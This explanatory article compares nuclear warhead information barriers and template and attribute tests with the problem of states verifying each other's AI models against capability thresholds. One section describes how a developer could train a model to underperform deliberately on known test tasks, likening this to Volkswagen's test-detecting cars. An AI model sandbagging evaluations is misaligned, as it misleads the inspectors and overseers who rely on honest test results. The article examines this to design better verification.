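# Nuclear warhead information barriers as a model for testing AI capabilities

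## The inspection problem in warhead dismantlement and in AI testing

An information barrier is a combination of equipment and procedures that measures a secret object and shows an inspector only the answer to a question agreed in advance, such as whether a sealed container holds more than two kilograms of plutonium. American weapons laboratories began work on such barriers in the late 1980s, and Russian and British laboratories later built their own, so that one country could check another's nuclear warheads without learning how to make them. No treaty has used one yet. Testing AI models now poses a similar problem. Governments and independent testers want to know whether a model can do something dangerous, but the model's owner, for good reasons, will not hand it over.

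### Counting missiles

The main arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow worked without anyone examining a warhead. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of missiles but, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), had no provision for monitoring warheads. START I (1991) and New START (2010) did limit warheads, but the parties counted them through the missiles and bombers that carried them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the inspectors' methods as mostly simple, such as counting and measuring lengths. Inspectors visited only the sites that the other side had declared, and states relied on satellites and other intelligence to look for secret ones. Silos, submarines and heavy bombers suit this kind of inspection because they are large and few, and they also seemed a fair proxy for a state's power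 to strike.

Missiles are an incomplete proxy for warheads. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, put the combined American and Russian total in the last New START data exchanges at 2,893 deployed warheads. The treaty, which expired in February 2026, neither limited nor counted warheads in storage, shorter-range "tactical" weapons or retired warheads. A stored warhead has no missile to stand in for it. Under a treaty that capped all warheads, inspectors would therefore have to check individual warheads, both in storage and on their way to dismantlement, as Yan and Glaser point out in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*.

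For research purposes, dismantlement means separating a warhead's nuclear material from its high explosives. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (2017), in a joint report with the United Kingdom, describes the process in simple terms, with one container entering the facility and two leaving, one holding the nuclear material and the other the explosives. Inspectors need to know that the first container held a real warhead, because a state could send in dummies, get credit for disarming and keep its warheads.

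### Why the host cannot open the container

The literature calls the party whose warhead is inspected the host. The inspector checks the host's declaration. Most of the difficulty would disappear if the host opened the container and let the inspector look, but two things prevent this.

One reason to withhold warhead details is military secrecy. According to Kowitt and colleagues, details such as a weapon's yield relative to its mass, or the techniques for making it small, could help another state build a weapon sooner or improve the weapons it has. An adversary could also use them to model the host's arsenal more precisely, which could weaken the host's confidence in its deterrent.

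The other is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article I, in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), binds the nuclear-weapon states "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a state without nuclear weapons to acquire them. Taken literally, that clause would not stop Russia from showing a warhead to an American, because the United States already has nuclear weapons. Governments read it more broadly. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012), a review of the British programme by outside scientists and a retired general, reports a common view that nobody may pass on design information learned during an inspection. Britain goes further and holds that the inspector must not learn it at all. This strict reading makes sense if inspectors might come from an international agency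 or from states without nuclear weapons, and it makes information barriers necessary even between friendly states.

Field Test 34, an early American trial held in 1967, found that inspectors made more mistakes when secrecy limited what they could see. According to Anderson and colleagues, the organisers presented inspection teams with 72 objects for dismantlement, 40 of them real weapons and 32 fakes, and varied how much each team could see. With the least access, fewer than half of the inspectors' judgements were right, whereas calling every object genuine would have scored 56 per cent. With the most access, about 80 per cent were right. The final report concluded that high certainty requires high access, which conflicts with the need to protect classified information. The 1967 inspectors had no information barrier. Such barriers are meant to avoid this conflict by giving an instrument full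 access and the inspector only its verdict.

### What an instrument can detect

An instrument can detect properties of a warhead through a closed container because the material inside is radioactive. Nuclear weapons contain kilograms of fissile material, in practice plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Atoms of fissile material split when neutrons strike them and release more neutrons, so a chain reaction can run. Yan and Glaser note that the United States has declassified the statement that, hypothetically, four kilograms of plutonium are enough for one nuclear explosive.

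Plutonium comes in several isotopes, which are variants of an element with different numbers of neutrons. Weapon designers want plutonium-239. Plutonium-240 is an impurity that makes the material less suitable for weapons, but it helps inspectors because its atoms split spontaneously and emit neutrons. Neutron radiation is quite easy to detect from plutonium and very hard to detect from uranium. Anderson and colleagues give rough rates of 60,000 neutrons per second for a kilogram of weapons-grade plutonium and one per second for the same mass of weapons-grade uranium.

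The other signal is gamma radiation, high-energy light that atomic nuclei give off as they decay. Each isotope emits it at characteristic energies. A good detector sorts the rays by energy and produces a spectrum, a graph whose peaks show which isotopes are present and in what proportions.

Soviet and American scientists tried both methods in 1989 on a missile warhead aboard the cruiser *Slava*, moored in the Black Sea. The Americans placed a germanium detector about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead for about 20 minutes. The spectrum had peaks from plutonium-239 and uranium-235, and they used it to work out the uranium's enrichment. They could also tell that the uranium had once been reactor fuel, because the spectrum showed uranium-232. Meanwhile, a Soviet helicopter flying 30 to 80 metres above the ship located the warhead by detecting neutrons from its plutonium-240.

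That single reading apparently gave away no sensitive design information. But Anderson and colleagues explain that a full gamma spectrum, taken from a metre or two away, would reveal the isotopic make-up and geometry of the fissile material, and that moving the detector around would also reveal the composition and thickness of the other materials in the weapon. They asked whether the host could release some harmless part of the spectrum. The view at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's warheads, was: "If it's useful, it's too sensitive to give away."

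An information barrier therefore keeps the whole spectrum inside a closed system and outputs only the answer to a question both sides have agreed on beforehand, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. Some designs test the object against agreed properties of this kind, while others compare it with the stored signature of a warhead already known to be real. Kowitt and colleagues observe that this approach moves the problem of trust from the warhead to the barrier. The host has to believe that the barrier does not leak information, and the inspector has to believe that its answer is correct.

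### Two states and one threshold

The corresponding secret in AI is a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what it does. Weights are in one respect more sensitive than a warhead design, because anyone who copies them and has powerful enough computers can run the model, whereas a state that stole a design would still need plutonium and a weapons industry. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training an advanced commercial model at tens of millions of dollars and add that governments increasingly regard the security of weights as a national security issue.

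Suppose two rival states, A and B, fear AI models that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. They agree on a hundred break-in tasks of a certain kind and difficulty, and that neither will run a model that can complete more than twenty. This figure is a capability threshold, which is an agreed level of performance on a dangerous task that triggers an obligation, in this case to shut the model down. State A finishes a new model and declares that it is below the threshold. Inspectors from B come to check, and A's inspectors will do the same when B finishes its next model.

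No such agreement exists, though parts of one have been discussed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China might each verify that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement on AI, and one case they work through is states testing each other's models. The idea has gone further among companies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI developers to agree on these limits and require safeguards before each step up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and let it inform shared safety standards. Perplexity tracks general ability, so it would not settle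 whether A's model can break into networks. The scheme also relies on companies publishing their own figures, and A would not expect B to be that candid.

Even with an honest host, B's inspectors would face a difficulty that does not arise with a plutonium detector, because a model's score depends on how it is tested. The same model might complete eight of the hundred tasks when an inspector merely types in the instructions, and thirty when it has good hacking software, a carefully written prompt and some extra training on similar problems. Elicitation is the general name for the means a tester uses to draw out a model's best performance. The agreement is about best performance, since A could use all of these means after the inspectors had gone home. For the same reason, Bucknall and colleagues say, testers who want to know a model's upper limit need a version without the safety training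 that makes it refuse harmful requests. Otherwise, a refusal would look like an inability.

Scher and Thiergart list three requirements for one state to test another's model. The inspectors must test the correct model, the procedure must be secure for both parties, and the test must measure what it is meant to measure. They regard security and model identity as mostly narrow technical problems, and effective testing as a long scientific project that may not succeed for very advanced systems.

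### Secrets on both sides

Bucknall and colleagues list what State A would want to hide besides its model's weights, including the architecture, the training methods and data, and the details of its safeguards. Better architectures and training methods let a rival reach the same performance with less computing power. Even the score may be sensitive. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hesitated to publish its perplexity figures because they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. So A would want B to learn only that the model is below the threshold, much as a warhead's owner will confirm that it contains more than two kilograms of plutonium but will not say how much.

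The cases are parallel up to this point, but in AI testing B has secrets too, so changing the warhead barrier's hardware isn't enough. If A sees the hundred tasks beforehand, it can train the model on them, and the score is then a poor guide to the model's ability at other break-ins. Models can also be trained on test questions by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of roughly half of the 31 models it examined. Under a cap, A has a reason to train the model to fail instead. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives this as a reason for hiding a test's content, since a developer who knows the tasks can train a model to underperform on exactly those.

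Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars recognised the official test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel and ran their emission controls differently on the road. An AI developer would not need to rely on such clues, because it usually knows when a test is taking place.

B's elicitation methods are also sensitive because the most effective known way to get a model to break into networks would help anyone who wants to do so, and B is unlikely to share it with its rival.

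Bucknall and colleagues describe the problem using sets. In terms of a host and an inspector, P_H is the information the host wants to keep private, and R_I is the information the inspector requires from the host. Likewise, P_I is the information the inspector wants to keep private, and R_H is the information the host requires from the inspector. A privacy problem exists if P_H and R_I overlap, meaning the inspector needs something the host wants to hide. The problem is mutual if P_I and R_H also overlap.

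For warheads, the first overlap is large and the second is close to empty. The inspector has almost nothing to conceal because, as Anderson and colleagues say outright, the inspection method must be unclassified and agreed with the host. This openness does little harm, because physics limits how a host can use its knowledge of the method to cheat. A host might add isotopes that imitate plutonium to some extent, but none can match both the energies of plutonium's radiation and its rate of decay. No comparable limit stops an AI developer from training a model on a test the developer has seen.

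The host also needs assurances from the inspector. If the barrier indicates that A's model has crossed the line, A will want to know that the hidden tasks were of the agreed difficulty and that B's secret software contained nothing meant to copy the weights. The easiest way to reassure A is to let it examine the tasks and software, but that would destroy the test.

Some people would let the host see the test anyway, because a developer knows its own model best and can help. After the organisation now called METR tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have made the audit more successful if it had known more about the approach. Bucknall and colleagues quote this statement. The claim is plausible where the host wants the test to work, but State A wants to keep its model, so it may want the test to fail.

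Parties on good terms can at least possibly hide both sides' secrets during a test. Trask and colleagues ran a private set of test questions against a proprietary Google model, using hardware meant to keep the questions from Google and the weights from the testers. Google took part willingly, supplied the cloud computers as well as the model, and had no treaty to evade. The test leaves open whether a barrier between two states that expect each other to cheat could show if an AI model is above or below an agreed threshold, while keeping the host's weights and the inspector's elicitation methods secret.

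## Measuring a warhead behind a barrier with attributes and templates

Attributes are agreed properties that a barrier can test, and a template is the stored signature of a real warhead. Most instruments use one or the other.

### From the detector to the display

Around 2000, Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, built an instrument for each method. The Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) tests attributes, and the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) compares templates. Both use the same sort of steel box to protect classified data. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001) explain how a measurement passes through it in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*.

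TRIS detects gamma rays with a sodium iodide crystal about five centimetres across. A gamma ray that strikes the crystal produces a flash of light, and a more energetic ray produces a brighter flash. An analyser sorts the flashes by brightness to produce a spectrum. Operators first measure the background with a tungsten shield in front of the detector, and the system sets its energy scale using two thorium peaks from a small built-in source. Then they remove the shield and measure the warhead.

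The spectrum goes into the steel box, which holds two identical small computers. The one called red handles classified data and does the analysis. The one called black handles no classified data and runs a hand-held device with a keypad and a four-line screen, which is all the inspector sees. A steel plate about a centimetre thick separates the computers and blocks radio signals, and they communicate only by light shining through pinholes in the plate.

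While the box handles classified data, only whole numbers cross the plate. For example, if 12 stands for "template confirmed" and 13 for "template not confirmed", the red computer sends one of these numbers when it finishes, and the black computer looks it up in a fixed list and displays the message. Longer strings for checking the software and the template also cross, but only before the red computer has measured or read anything classified. Sandia aimed to ensure that no single fault could release a secret. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a third version of TRIS that puts the red and black computers in separate boxes.

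The host supplies all of this equipment. Under the missile treaties, inspectors brought their own radiation detectors, but Seager and colleagues rank protecting classified information above everything else, which rules out foreign instruments. The inspectors therefore have to trust the host's equipment.

### Three lights at Sarov

The Russian attribute instrument, the AVNG, shows a red or green light for each of three tests: whether plutonium is present, whether there is more than two kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as it is in weapons-grade material. VNIIEF, a Russian weapons institute in Sarov, built the AVNG under contract to the American laboratory at Los Alamos. The work began under the Trilateral Initiative, a plan for international inspection of surplus weapons plutonium. The initiative ended in 2002 with the instrument unfinished.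 *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes the trial that VNIIEF held in June 2009.

The AVNG has two detectors. A germanium detector measures the gamma spectrum, which is used to test for plutonium's presence and for the ratio. A neutron multiplicity counter surrounds the container and is used to determine the mass. It records how many neutrons arrive almost together, since one splitting atom releases several at once. A plain neutron count would be easy to fool because, as Mitchell and Tolk (2000) point out in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System*, it cannot distinguish plutonium from another neutron source such as californium-252.

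From these bursts the computer can work out the mass of plutonium-240, the isotope that splits on its own. It then needs the isotope measurement to get from there to the total. For example, 227 grams of plutonium-240, in material that is 6.52 per cent plutonium-240, means about 3,480 grams of plutonium altogether. (Other isotopes add a small correction.)

VNIIEF made four test sources out of plutonium dioxide powder. Livke, Bulatov and colleagues (2010), in *Reference Material Manufacture and Certification for the AVNG*, give their certified values:

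| Plutonium mass (grams) | Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 | Correct result for mass and ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 994 | 0.072 | fails on mass |
| 3,477 | 0.072 | passes both |
| 999 | 0.254 | fails both |
| 2,006 | 0.107 | fails on ratio |

The AVNG has an open mode, which displays all the detector data, and a secure mode, which displays only the lights. In open mode, inspectors can compare the readings for a known source with its certificate, which gives them some reason to believe the lights in secure mode. The danger for the host is that somebody measures a warhead in open mode by mistake, so VNIIEF marked the containers of its unclassified sources with grooves, which the AVNG had to detect before it would run in open mode.

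The American observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area, and each afternoon they watched a video of that morning's measurements. To check that the video was genuine, they phoned the operators and asked them to do things like smile and wave at the camera. Each morning they also handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the video.

The operators measured all three sources, and the 3,477-gram one turned all three lights green. They also measured an imitation containing californium, for its neutrons, and europium, for its wide range of gamma rays. On the last day they filled in the groove on one container, so that the AVNG would treat it as classified, and measured it again with only the lights showing. Then they opened a door in secure mode, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power. The AVNG shut down as designed, and every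 measurement gave the correct lights.

Kondratov and colleagues list no runs with the 2,006-gram source, which is closest to both limits. *Testing the AVNG* mentions threshold tests before the demonstration, but the visitors saw only clear-cut cases.

### Six attributes, and a single detector

American laboratories had held a similar demonstration in August 2000, when a Russian delegation came to Los Alamos. Their system tested six attributes, which Yan and Glaser list as the presence of plutonium, its isotope ratio, its mass, its age, the absence of oxide, and symmetry. The ratio limit was again 0.1, and the cutoff between old and new plutonium was 1 January 1997. An object counted as symmetrical if the readings from eight banks of neutron detectors were all within 15 per cent of their average. The Americans first measured two unclassified samples in open mode and then put a real weapon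 component behind the barrier. Afterwards the Russians chose one of the samples, 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide, for a second run in secure mode, to check whether the lights matched the earlier result.

The mass threshold was only 500 grams. The United States had already disclosed that every American weapon core containing plutonium contains at least that much, so the test revealed no secrets. But a low threshold also excludes fewer objects. Göttsche and Kirchner (2014), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, argue that if thresholds are too far from the true values, the test no longer singles out warheads and loses its point. They suggest that the designers may have chosen 500 grams partly to allow for shielding, which makes an object appear to contain less plutonium than it does.

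TRADS shows how large that effect can be. A neutron multiplicity counter has to enclose the object, and one big enough for a complete warhead would be very large and expensive. Mitchell and Tolk instead put a single germanium detector on a battery-powered cart, one metre from the centre of the warhead, and measured for ten minutes. However, most gamma rays from deep inside a lump of plutonium do not get out. Göttsche and Kirchner estimate that 2.4 millimetres of plutonium stops half of the rays with an energy of 600 kiloelectronvolts (keV, the usual unit of gamma-ray energy).

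The fraction of rays that gets through a layer of material is e^(−μx), where x is the amount of material in the way and μ depends on the energy of the ray. A smaller fraction of low-energy rays gets through, so in principle the relative heights of three or more peaks would reveal both the shielding and the amount of plutonium behind it. Mitchell and Tolk could not measure the peaks precisely enough for this, so they also used the rays that had scattered slightly on the way out and lost a little energy. These rays show up as a step in the spectrum just below each peak. TRADS uses the peaks and steps to calculate the smallest mass of plutonium that could have produced the spectrum.

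The calculation worked well on a plate 2.3 millimetres thick that contained 375 grams of plutonium-239, which TRADS estimated at about 330 grams. But it estimated only 290 grams for a solid ball that contained 2,230. A threshold that lets the ball pass would therefore have to be below 290 grams, and the plate would also pass, with about a sixth as much plutonium. An inspector who sees a pass from TRADS can be confident that the object contains at least the threshold amount, but not that it contains enough for a weapon.

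### How much margin to allow

Every reading has some error, so the two sides also have to agree how close to the limit a passing reading may be. For illustration, if the AVNG's ratio readings had a standard deviation of 0.01, about two in three would fall within 0.01 of the true value. A container that read 0.094 would pass, because the limit is 0.10. But if its true ratio were exactly 0.10, it would still read 0.094 or lower about 27 per cent of the time. A cautious inspector might want a safety margin and pass only readings below 0.09, in which case this container would fail.

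The next table shows the drawbacks of such a margin. It uses two of the ratios from the Sarov sources, 0.072 to represent a genuine item and 0.107 to represent a substitute just over the limit.

| A reading passes if it is below | Genuine item (0.072) wrongly fails | Substitute (0.107) wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (no margin) | 0.3% | 24% |
| 0.09 | 3.6% | 4.5% |
| 0.08 | 21% | 0.3% |

With the cutoff at 0.09, three or four of every hundred real warheads would fail, and each failure would look like an attempt to cheat. At 0.08, about twenty would fail. Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Measuring for longer can reduce both, because random error shrinks with the square root of the time. Measuring for four times as long would halve the error to 0.005, and with the cutoff at 0.09 each kind of mistake would happen less than once in a thousand tests.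 But longer measurement does not remove a constant bias, and Göttsche and Kirchner report some bias in two programs that calculate this ratio.

The inspector could reasonably do without a margin for the isotope ratio. A host would gain little by substituting material at 0.107, because it differs little from weapons plutonium. Plutonium from ordinary reactor fuel is a more tempting substitute, but a source at 0.254 would be fifteen standard deviations over the limit. The mass threshold is harder to apply without a margin. Livke and colleagues report that when Russian testers measured the four sources with neutron counters, the results differed from the certified masses by 0.6 to 4.5 per cent. An error of 4.5 per cent on the 2,006-gram source is 90 grams, and that source is only 6 grams above the threshold.

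The same arithmetic would apply to the imaginary agreement in which states A and B cap an AI model at twenty break-in tasks out of a hundred. Because each test draws only a hundred tasks at random, a model able to do 24 per cent of all such tasks would score twenty or lower on about one test in five.

### Matching a spectrum to a template

Template measurements don't require anyone to specify a mass or a ratio. Brookhaven National Laboratory proposed one of the early template systems, Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology (CIVET), in 1988. It took a detailed gamma spectrum with a germanium detector and kept the spectrum inside the system. According to Yan and Glaser, American teams used it successfully on warheads and components during the 1990s. Sandia also built a simpler instrument without a barrier. Staff at Pantex, the American plant that assembles and dismantles warheads,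 have used it since 1994 to confirm which type of plutonium core a container holds.

TRIS grew out of that work. It uses a cruder detector than CIVET and discards most of the detail. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, find it remarkable that it manages with only sixteen numbers, each of them the count of gamma rays in one band of energies. Seager (2007), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, lists the bands. One of them, from 172 to 198 keV, contains a peak from uranium-235, and another, from 936 to 1,090 keV, a peak from uranium-238. The comparison leaves out two bands, one because it is sensitive to small errors in the energy scale and the other because it varies between batches of plutonium. (The 2001 paper gives 17 bands, perhaps because one of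 the sixteen joins two separate stretches of the spectrum.)

To compare an object with the template, the red computer calculates a reduced chi-square, a standard measure of how badly two sets of numbers disagree:

D = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ − tᵢ)² / σᵢ²

N is the number of bands compared, fourteen here. For each band i, xᵢ is the count from the object after subtracting the background, tᵢ is the count in the template, and σᵢ is the difference expected between two genuine warheads of the same type, which comes partly from the randomness of radioactive decay and partly from small differences in isotopes between warheads. Σ adds up the results for all the bands. TRIS confirms the match if D is below 4. An object that differs from the template by exactly the expected amount in every band has a D of 1, and one that differs by twice that amount in every band has a D of 4 and fails.

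A discrepancy counts more in some bands than in others. Seager's list allows 1 per cent variation in the uranium-235 band but 20 per cent in a band containing a peak from americium-241, which builds up as plutonium ages. Ignoring the randomness of decay, a surplus of 2 per cent would add 4 to the sum in the uranium band and only 0.01 in the americium band. Because D is an average, good matches elsewhere can hide a large discrepancy in a single band. If thirteen bands matched exactly, the fourteenth could be off by seven times the expected amount and D would be only 3.5.

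Whether 4 is the right limit depends on how much real warheads vary, which has to be measured. *Template Measurement Approach* (Tewell, 2014), a set of slides by a Sandia scientist for a workshop with Chinese experts, argues that finding the achievable tolerance requires measuring a large population of like and unlike items. Tests at Pantex of CIVET, the forerunner of TRIS, and a third system from Oak Ridge showed that it was easy to distinguish weapons of different types but very hard to distinguish weapons of the same type.

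Gamma templates suit plutonium better than uranium, because the low-energy gamma rays from uranium-235 are easily absorbed inside the weapon. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Nuclear Material Identification System (NMIS) can avoid this problem by stimulating the object with an external radiation source and recording the resulting neutrons and gamma rays. In a blind trial, it correctly distinguished sixteen types of weapon and weapon component. The trial does not show that NMIS can protect secrets, because nobody seemed to have combined it with an information barrier at the time of Yan and Glaser's review.

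### The golden warhead

If the host supplies a dummy as the reference item, every later dummy will match it. Researchers call a reference item that both sides can trust a "golden warhead" or "golden copy".

The usual proposal is for the inspectors to pick a deployed missile at random, have the host remove its warhead, and make the template from that warhead. Kowitt and colleagues say this context gives confidence that the warhead is genuine, since a state that put dummies on its missiles would be weakening its own deterrent. If a state did put dummies on 40 of its 400 missiles, the inspectors would have a one in ten chance of picking one. Otherwise the template would be genuine, and any dummies the state later sent for dismantlement would fail to match it. The inspectors could also pick three warheads and compare them with one another, which would cut the chance of getting three dummies to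 about one in a thousand.

Random selection works less well for weapons no longer on missiles, such as retired types, because a state loses nothing by keeping dummies in a storeroom. Tewell mentions another option, running attribute tests on the reference item, but the template is then only as trustworthy as those tests.

The inspectors also have to be sure, perhaps years later, that nobody has changed the template, and they can't look at it because it is classified. TRIS handles this with a digital signature. The host and the inspector each supply a random number, and the red computer combines the two into a pair of keys. It signs the template with the private key, which disappears when the power goes off. Neither side can work out the private key from its own number alone. Both may keep the public key, which can only check signatures. At the next inspection, the red computer checks the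 signature before making any comparison, and the check fails if anyone has altered the template. Seager and colleagues store the template on a memory chip that accepts data only once.

Glaser and colleagues object that TRIS signs the template as a whole, so the host can never reveal just part of it to build confidence. They propose storing the numbers as holes in punched cards. A public mask laid over a card would reveal an agreed feature, such as the total count in certain bands, and cover the rest. The host could reveal more as trust grew.

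### What a decoy would need

A decoy needs only the agreed attributes to pass an attribute test. At Sarov, a can of oxide powder turned all three lights green. The American system of 2000 would have rejected the can because one of its six tests was for oxide, but a plain ball of old weapons-grade plutonium metal would probably have passed all six. A cheating state must still give up some plutonium, and the mass threshold determines how much. If a warhead held 4.2 kilograms, its metal would make two balls that exceed the AVNG's two-kilogram threshold, or eight that exceed a 500-gram threshold, and the state would get credit for dismantling two or eight warheads instead of one.

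A cheat could also hide lower-grade material under a skin of weapons-grade plutonium. Göttsche and Kirchner warn that because gamma rays come mostly from the surface, the measured isotope ratio describes only the outer layer. A skin covering the whole object would save little weapons-grade plutonium, since a layer one centimetre thick on a ball three centimetres in radius would contain more than two kilograms. A patch on the side facing the detector would need much less.

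Templates are harder to fool than attributes, and Yan and Glaser report general agreement on this. A decoy would have to match a particular weapon's radiation across many energy bands, and the inspectors would never name the quantities involved. But gamma templates also mainly measure an object's surface. *Low-resolution gamma-ray spectrometry for an information barrier* warns that the older systems may miss some kinds of cheating, and focuses on the removal of plutonium from an object's interior. The proposed remedy is to put a sheet of polyethylene in front of the detector. Neutrons from throughout the object reach the plastic, where hydrogen captures some of them and emits gamma rays of a known energy. This signal gets stronger as the mass of fissile material increases. So far, the evidence for this method comes from simulations. A template also cannot stop a host from presenting the same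 warhead twice, because warheads of the same type are hard to tell apart, so inspectors would need tags and seals as well.

An attribute system stores no secrets between inspections, and inspectors can try it on unclassified sources, but it cannot identify the type of weapon. A template system needs a reference item for every type and years of secure storage. Yan and Glaser conclude that templates suit large numbers of identical items and attributes suit mixed collections, and that attribute tests may be most useful as a supplement to templates.

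So far the host has wanted a green light, but a host who declares that a container holds no plutonium wants a red one and can cheat by shielding the plutonium. Göttsche and Kirchner put two millimetres of lead in front of a small plutonium sample and could no longer easily read its peaks at energies up to 170 keV, although the peaks around 640 keV were much less affected. They point out that if a spectrum contains signs of lead but none of plutonium, the plutonium may be absent or the lead may be hiding it. State A, which declares that its AI model is below a limit, is in the same position as the host who declares that there is no plutonium.

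### A neural network instead of a template

In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) at the China Institute of Atomic Energy propose doing without the golden warhead. They argue that inspectors can never be certain a template came from a real weapon, and that the template may leak secrets. They would replace it with a neural network, a program that learns to recognise patterns from examples.

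Their scheme is for uranium. A neutron source 30 centimetres from the warhead splits some of its uranium-235, but the source's neutrons are too slow to split much uranium-238. The neutrons that come out of the warhead pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes and reach a grid of detectors, where they leave visible bubbles. Plastic rods fill about 60 per cent of the holes, in a random pattern that the host chooses and the inspectors do not know. Without the wall, the bubbles show the warhead's round outline. The wall scrambles the outline differently for each pattern of rods.

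The team trained the network on simulated readings. The genuine examples included a published, simplified warhead model with 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In some of the fakes, the team cut the enrichment to 49 per cent or removed four kilograms of the uranium. In a real inspection, the host and the inspectors would run the simulations and train the network together, then seal the software.

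The team has tested the scheme only in simulation. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025), a reprint from the *South China Morning Post*, credits the network with "extremely high accuracy", but Lyu and colleagues give no accuracy figure. They explain how repeated rounds could expose cheating with a standard illustration from cryptography, in which someone claims to know the password to a door inside a ring-shaped cave. Someone who doesn't know it has an even chance of bluffing through each round, and so one chance in 65,536 of bluffing through sixteen. This calculation assumes that the rounds are independent. A network that mistakes a particular fake for a warhead may well make the same mistake with the next pattern of rods, in which case further rounds would add little.

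Lyu and colleagues also included loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead, and they want the network to classify these as genuine. They take this as a sign that the network does not depend on the weapon's design. It also means that a state could hand over loose uranium and keep the warhead, so the scheme amounts to an attribute test for uranium. The wall also may not hide enough. The fakes gave off markedly fewer neutrons than the real warheads, and the inspectors receive the counts. They could probably use their own simulations to estimate how much uranium-235 the warhead contains, which the host may want to keep secret.

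## What the US-UK and UK-Norway exercises found

From 2000, British and American scientists tested radiation detectors and information barriers on real warheads at working weapons plants. From 2007, Britain and Norway staged inspections between a fictional nuclear power and a fictional country without nuclear weapons. The detectors mostly worked as their designers had promised. Agreeing on who could check the equipment was harder, as was establishing that the object at the start of the process was a warhead.

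### Real warheads and the 1958 agreement

A prototype barrier may leak, so a government would be reckless to test one on a real warhead in front of foreigners. Britain and the United States could do so because their 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement allows them to exchange classified nuclear information. The National Nuclear Security Administration explains that if a prototype failed, the agreement already authorised the exchange of whatever had leaked, and both countries would continue to protect it. The scientists could also check an instrument's answer, because they were free to discuss afterwards what had been in the container.

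The same agreement limits what the trials can prove. British hosts had little to fear from American inspectors, who had no reason to think Britain was cheating. Success in these conditions is good evidence that an instrument can measure a warhead, but weak evidence that a barrier would withstand a host who wants to fool it or an inspector who wants the data inside.

### Six measurement campaigns

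The two countries compared their instruments in six joint campaigns.

| Date and place | Objects measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2001, Atomic Weapons Establishment | Warheads and components, during a dismantlement programme | Radiation measurements could give useful evidence |
| March 2003, Atomic Weapons Establishment | Unidentified classified British objects in sealed containers | CIVET, TRIS, TRADS and NMIS all showed promise, but a working plant's background radiation needs careful measurement |
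| June 2005, Livermore ("Rocky Ridge") | Unidentified American objects, some classified | Each technique confirmed some declared attributes and none confirmed all |
| September 2010, Idaho | Unclassified objects with some of the attributes of warhead parts | Techniques that use an outside radiation source worked despite high background, but none identified every object |
| April 2013, Atomic Weapons Establishment | A mock-up warhead from an exercise in 2011 | The TRADS mass estimate depends heavily on assumptions about the object |
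| July 2014, Atomic Weapons Establishment | The mock-up's fissile material in many arrangements | Data on how the shape of the material affects the readings |

The Rocky Ridge exercise, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, had a particularly careful design. The teams measured objects without knowing what they were and shared all the data. The organisers then gave them statements like those a host might make under a treaty. For each object and statement, the group had to agree whether the measurements were consistent with the statement, inconsistent with it, or inconclusive. The teams learned what the objects were only after making these judgments.

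The "cannot tell" option is important because many barriers lack it. The AVNG, for example, has to turn an ambiguous measurement into a red or green light, so an inspector who sees red has no way to know whether the host is cheating or the reading was poor.

After all the campaigns, the National Nuclear Security Administration concluded that no single technology had confirmed every attribute a host might declare. A combination could confirm a wide range of them, especially if it included instruments such as NMIS that use an outside radiation source. But these "active" instruments expose people nearby to radiation, and the weapons plants have approved few uses of them. They could also reveal more secrets, so they need a stronger information barrier.

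British scientists also measured Polaris and Trident warheads in their own programme. According to Anderson and colleagues, the results held few surprises.

### Mass estimates that depend on assumptions

TRADS relies on assumptions about an object to estimate its minimum mass of plutonium. The 2011 exercise showed that the estimate depends heavily on these assumptions, and the 2013 campaign used the same mock-up to study the problem. An inspector has difficulty checking the assumptions because the barrier hides the spectrum that might contradict them. The inspector has to either accept the host's description of the object or settle for a threshold low enough to allow for an error in it.

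Livermore scientists had a similar difficulty with neutrons. *Fission Meter Information Barrier Attribute Measurement System* (Kerr, Decman and colleagues, 2018) describes how they made a barrier by writing new software for a commercial neutron detector. The software calculates the mass of plutonium-240 and displays only whether it is above or below an agreed amount. The calculation assumes that the plutonium is metal and relies on a model of the fraction of neutrons the detector catches at a given distance.

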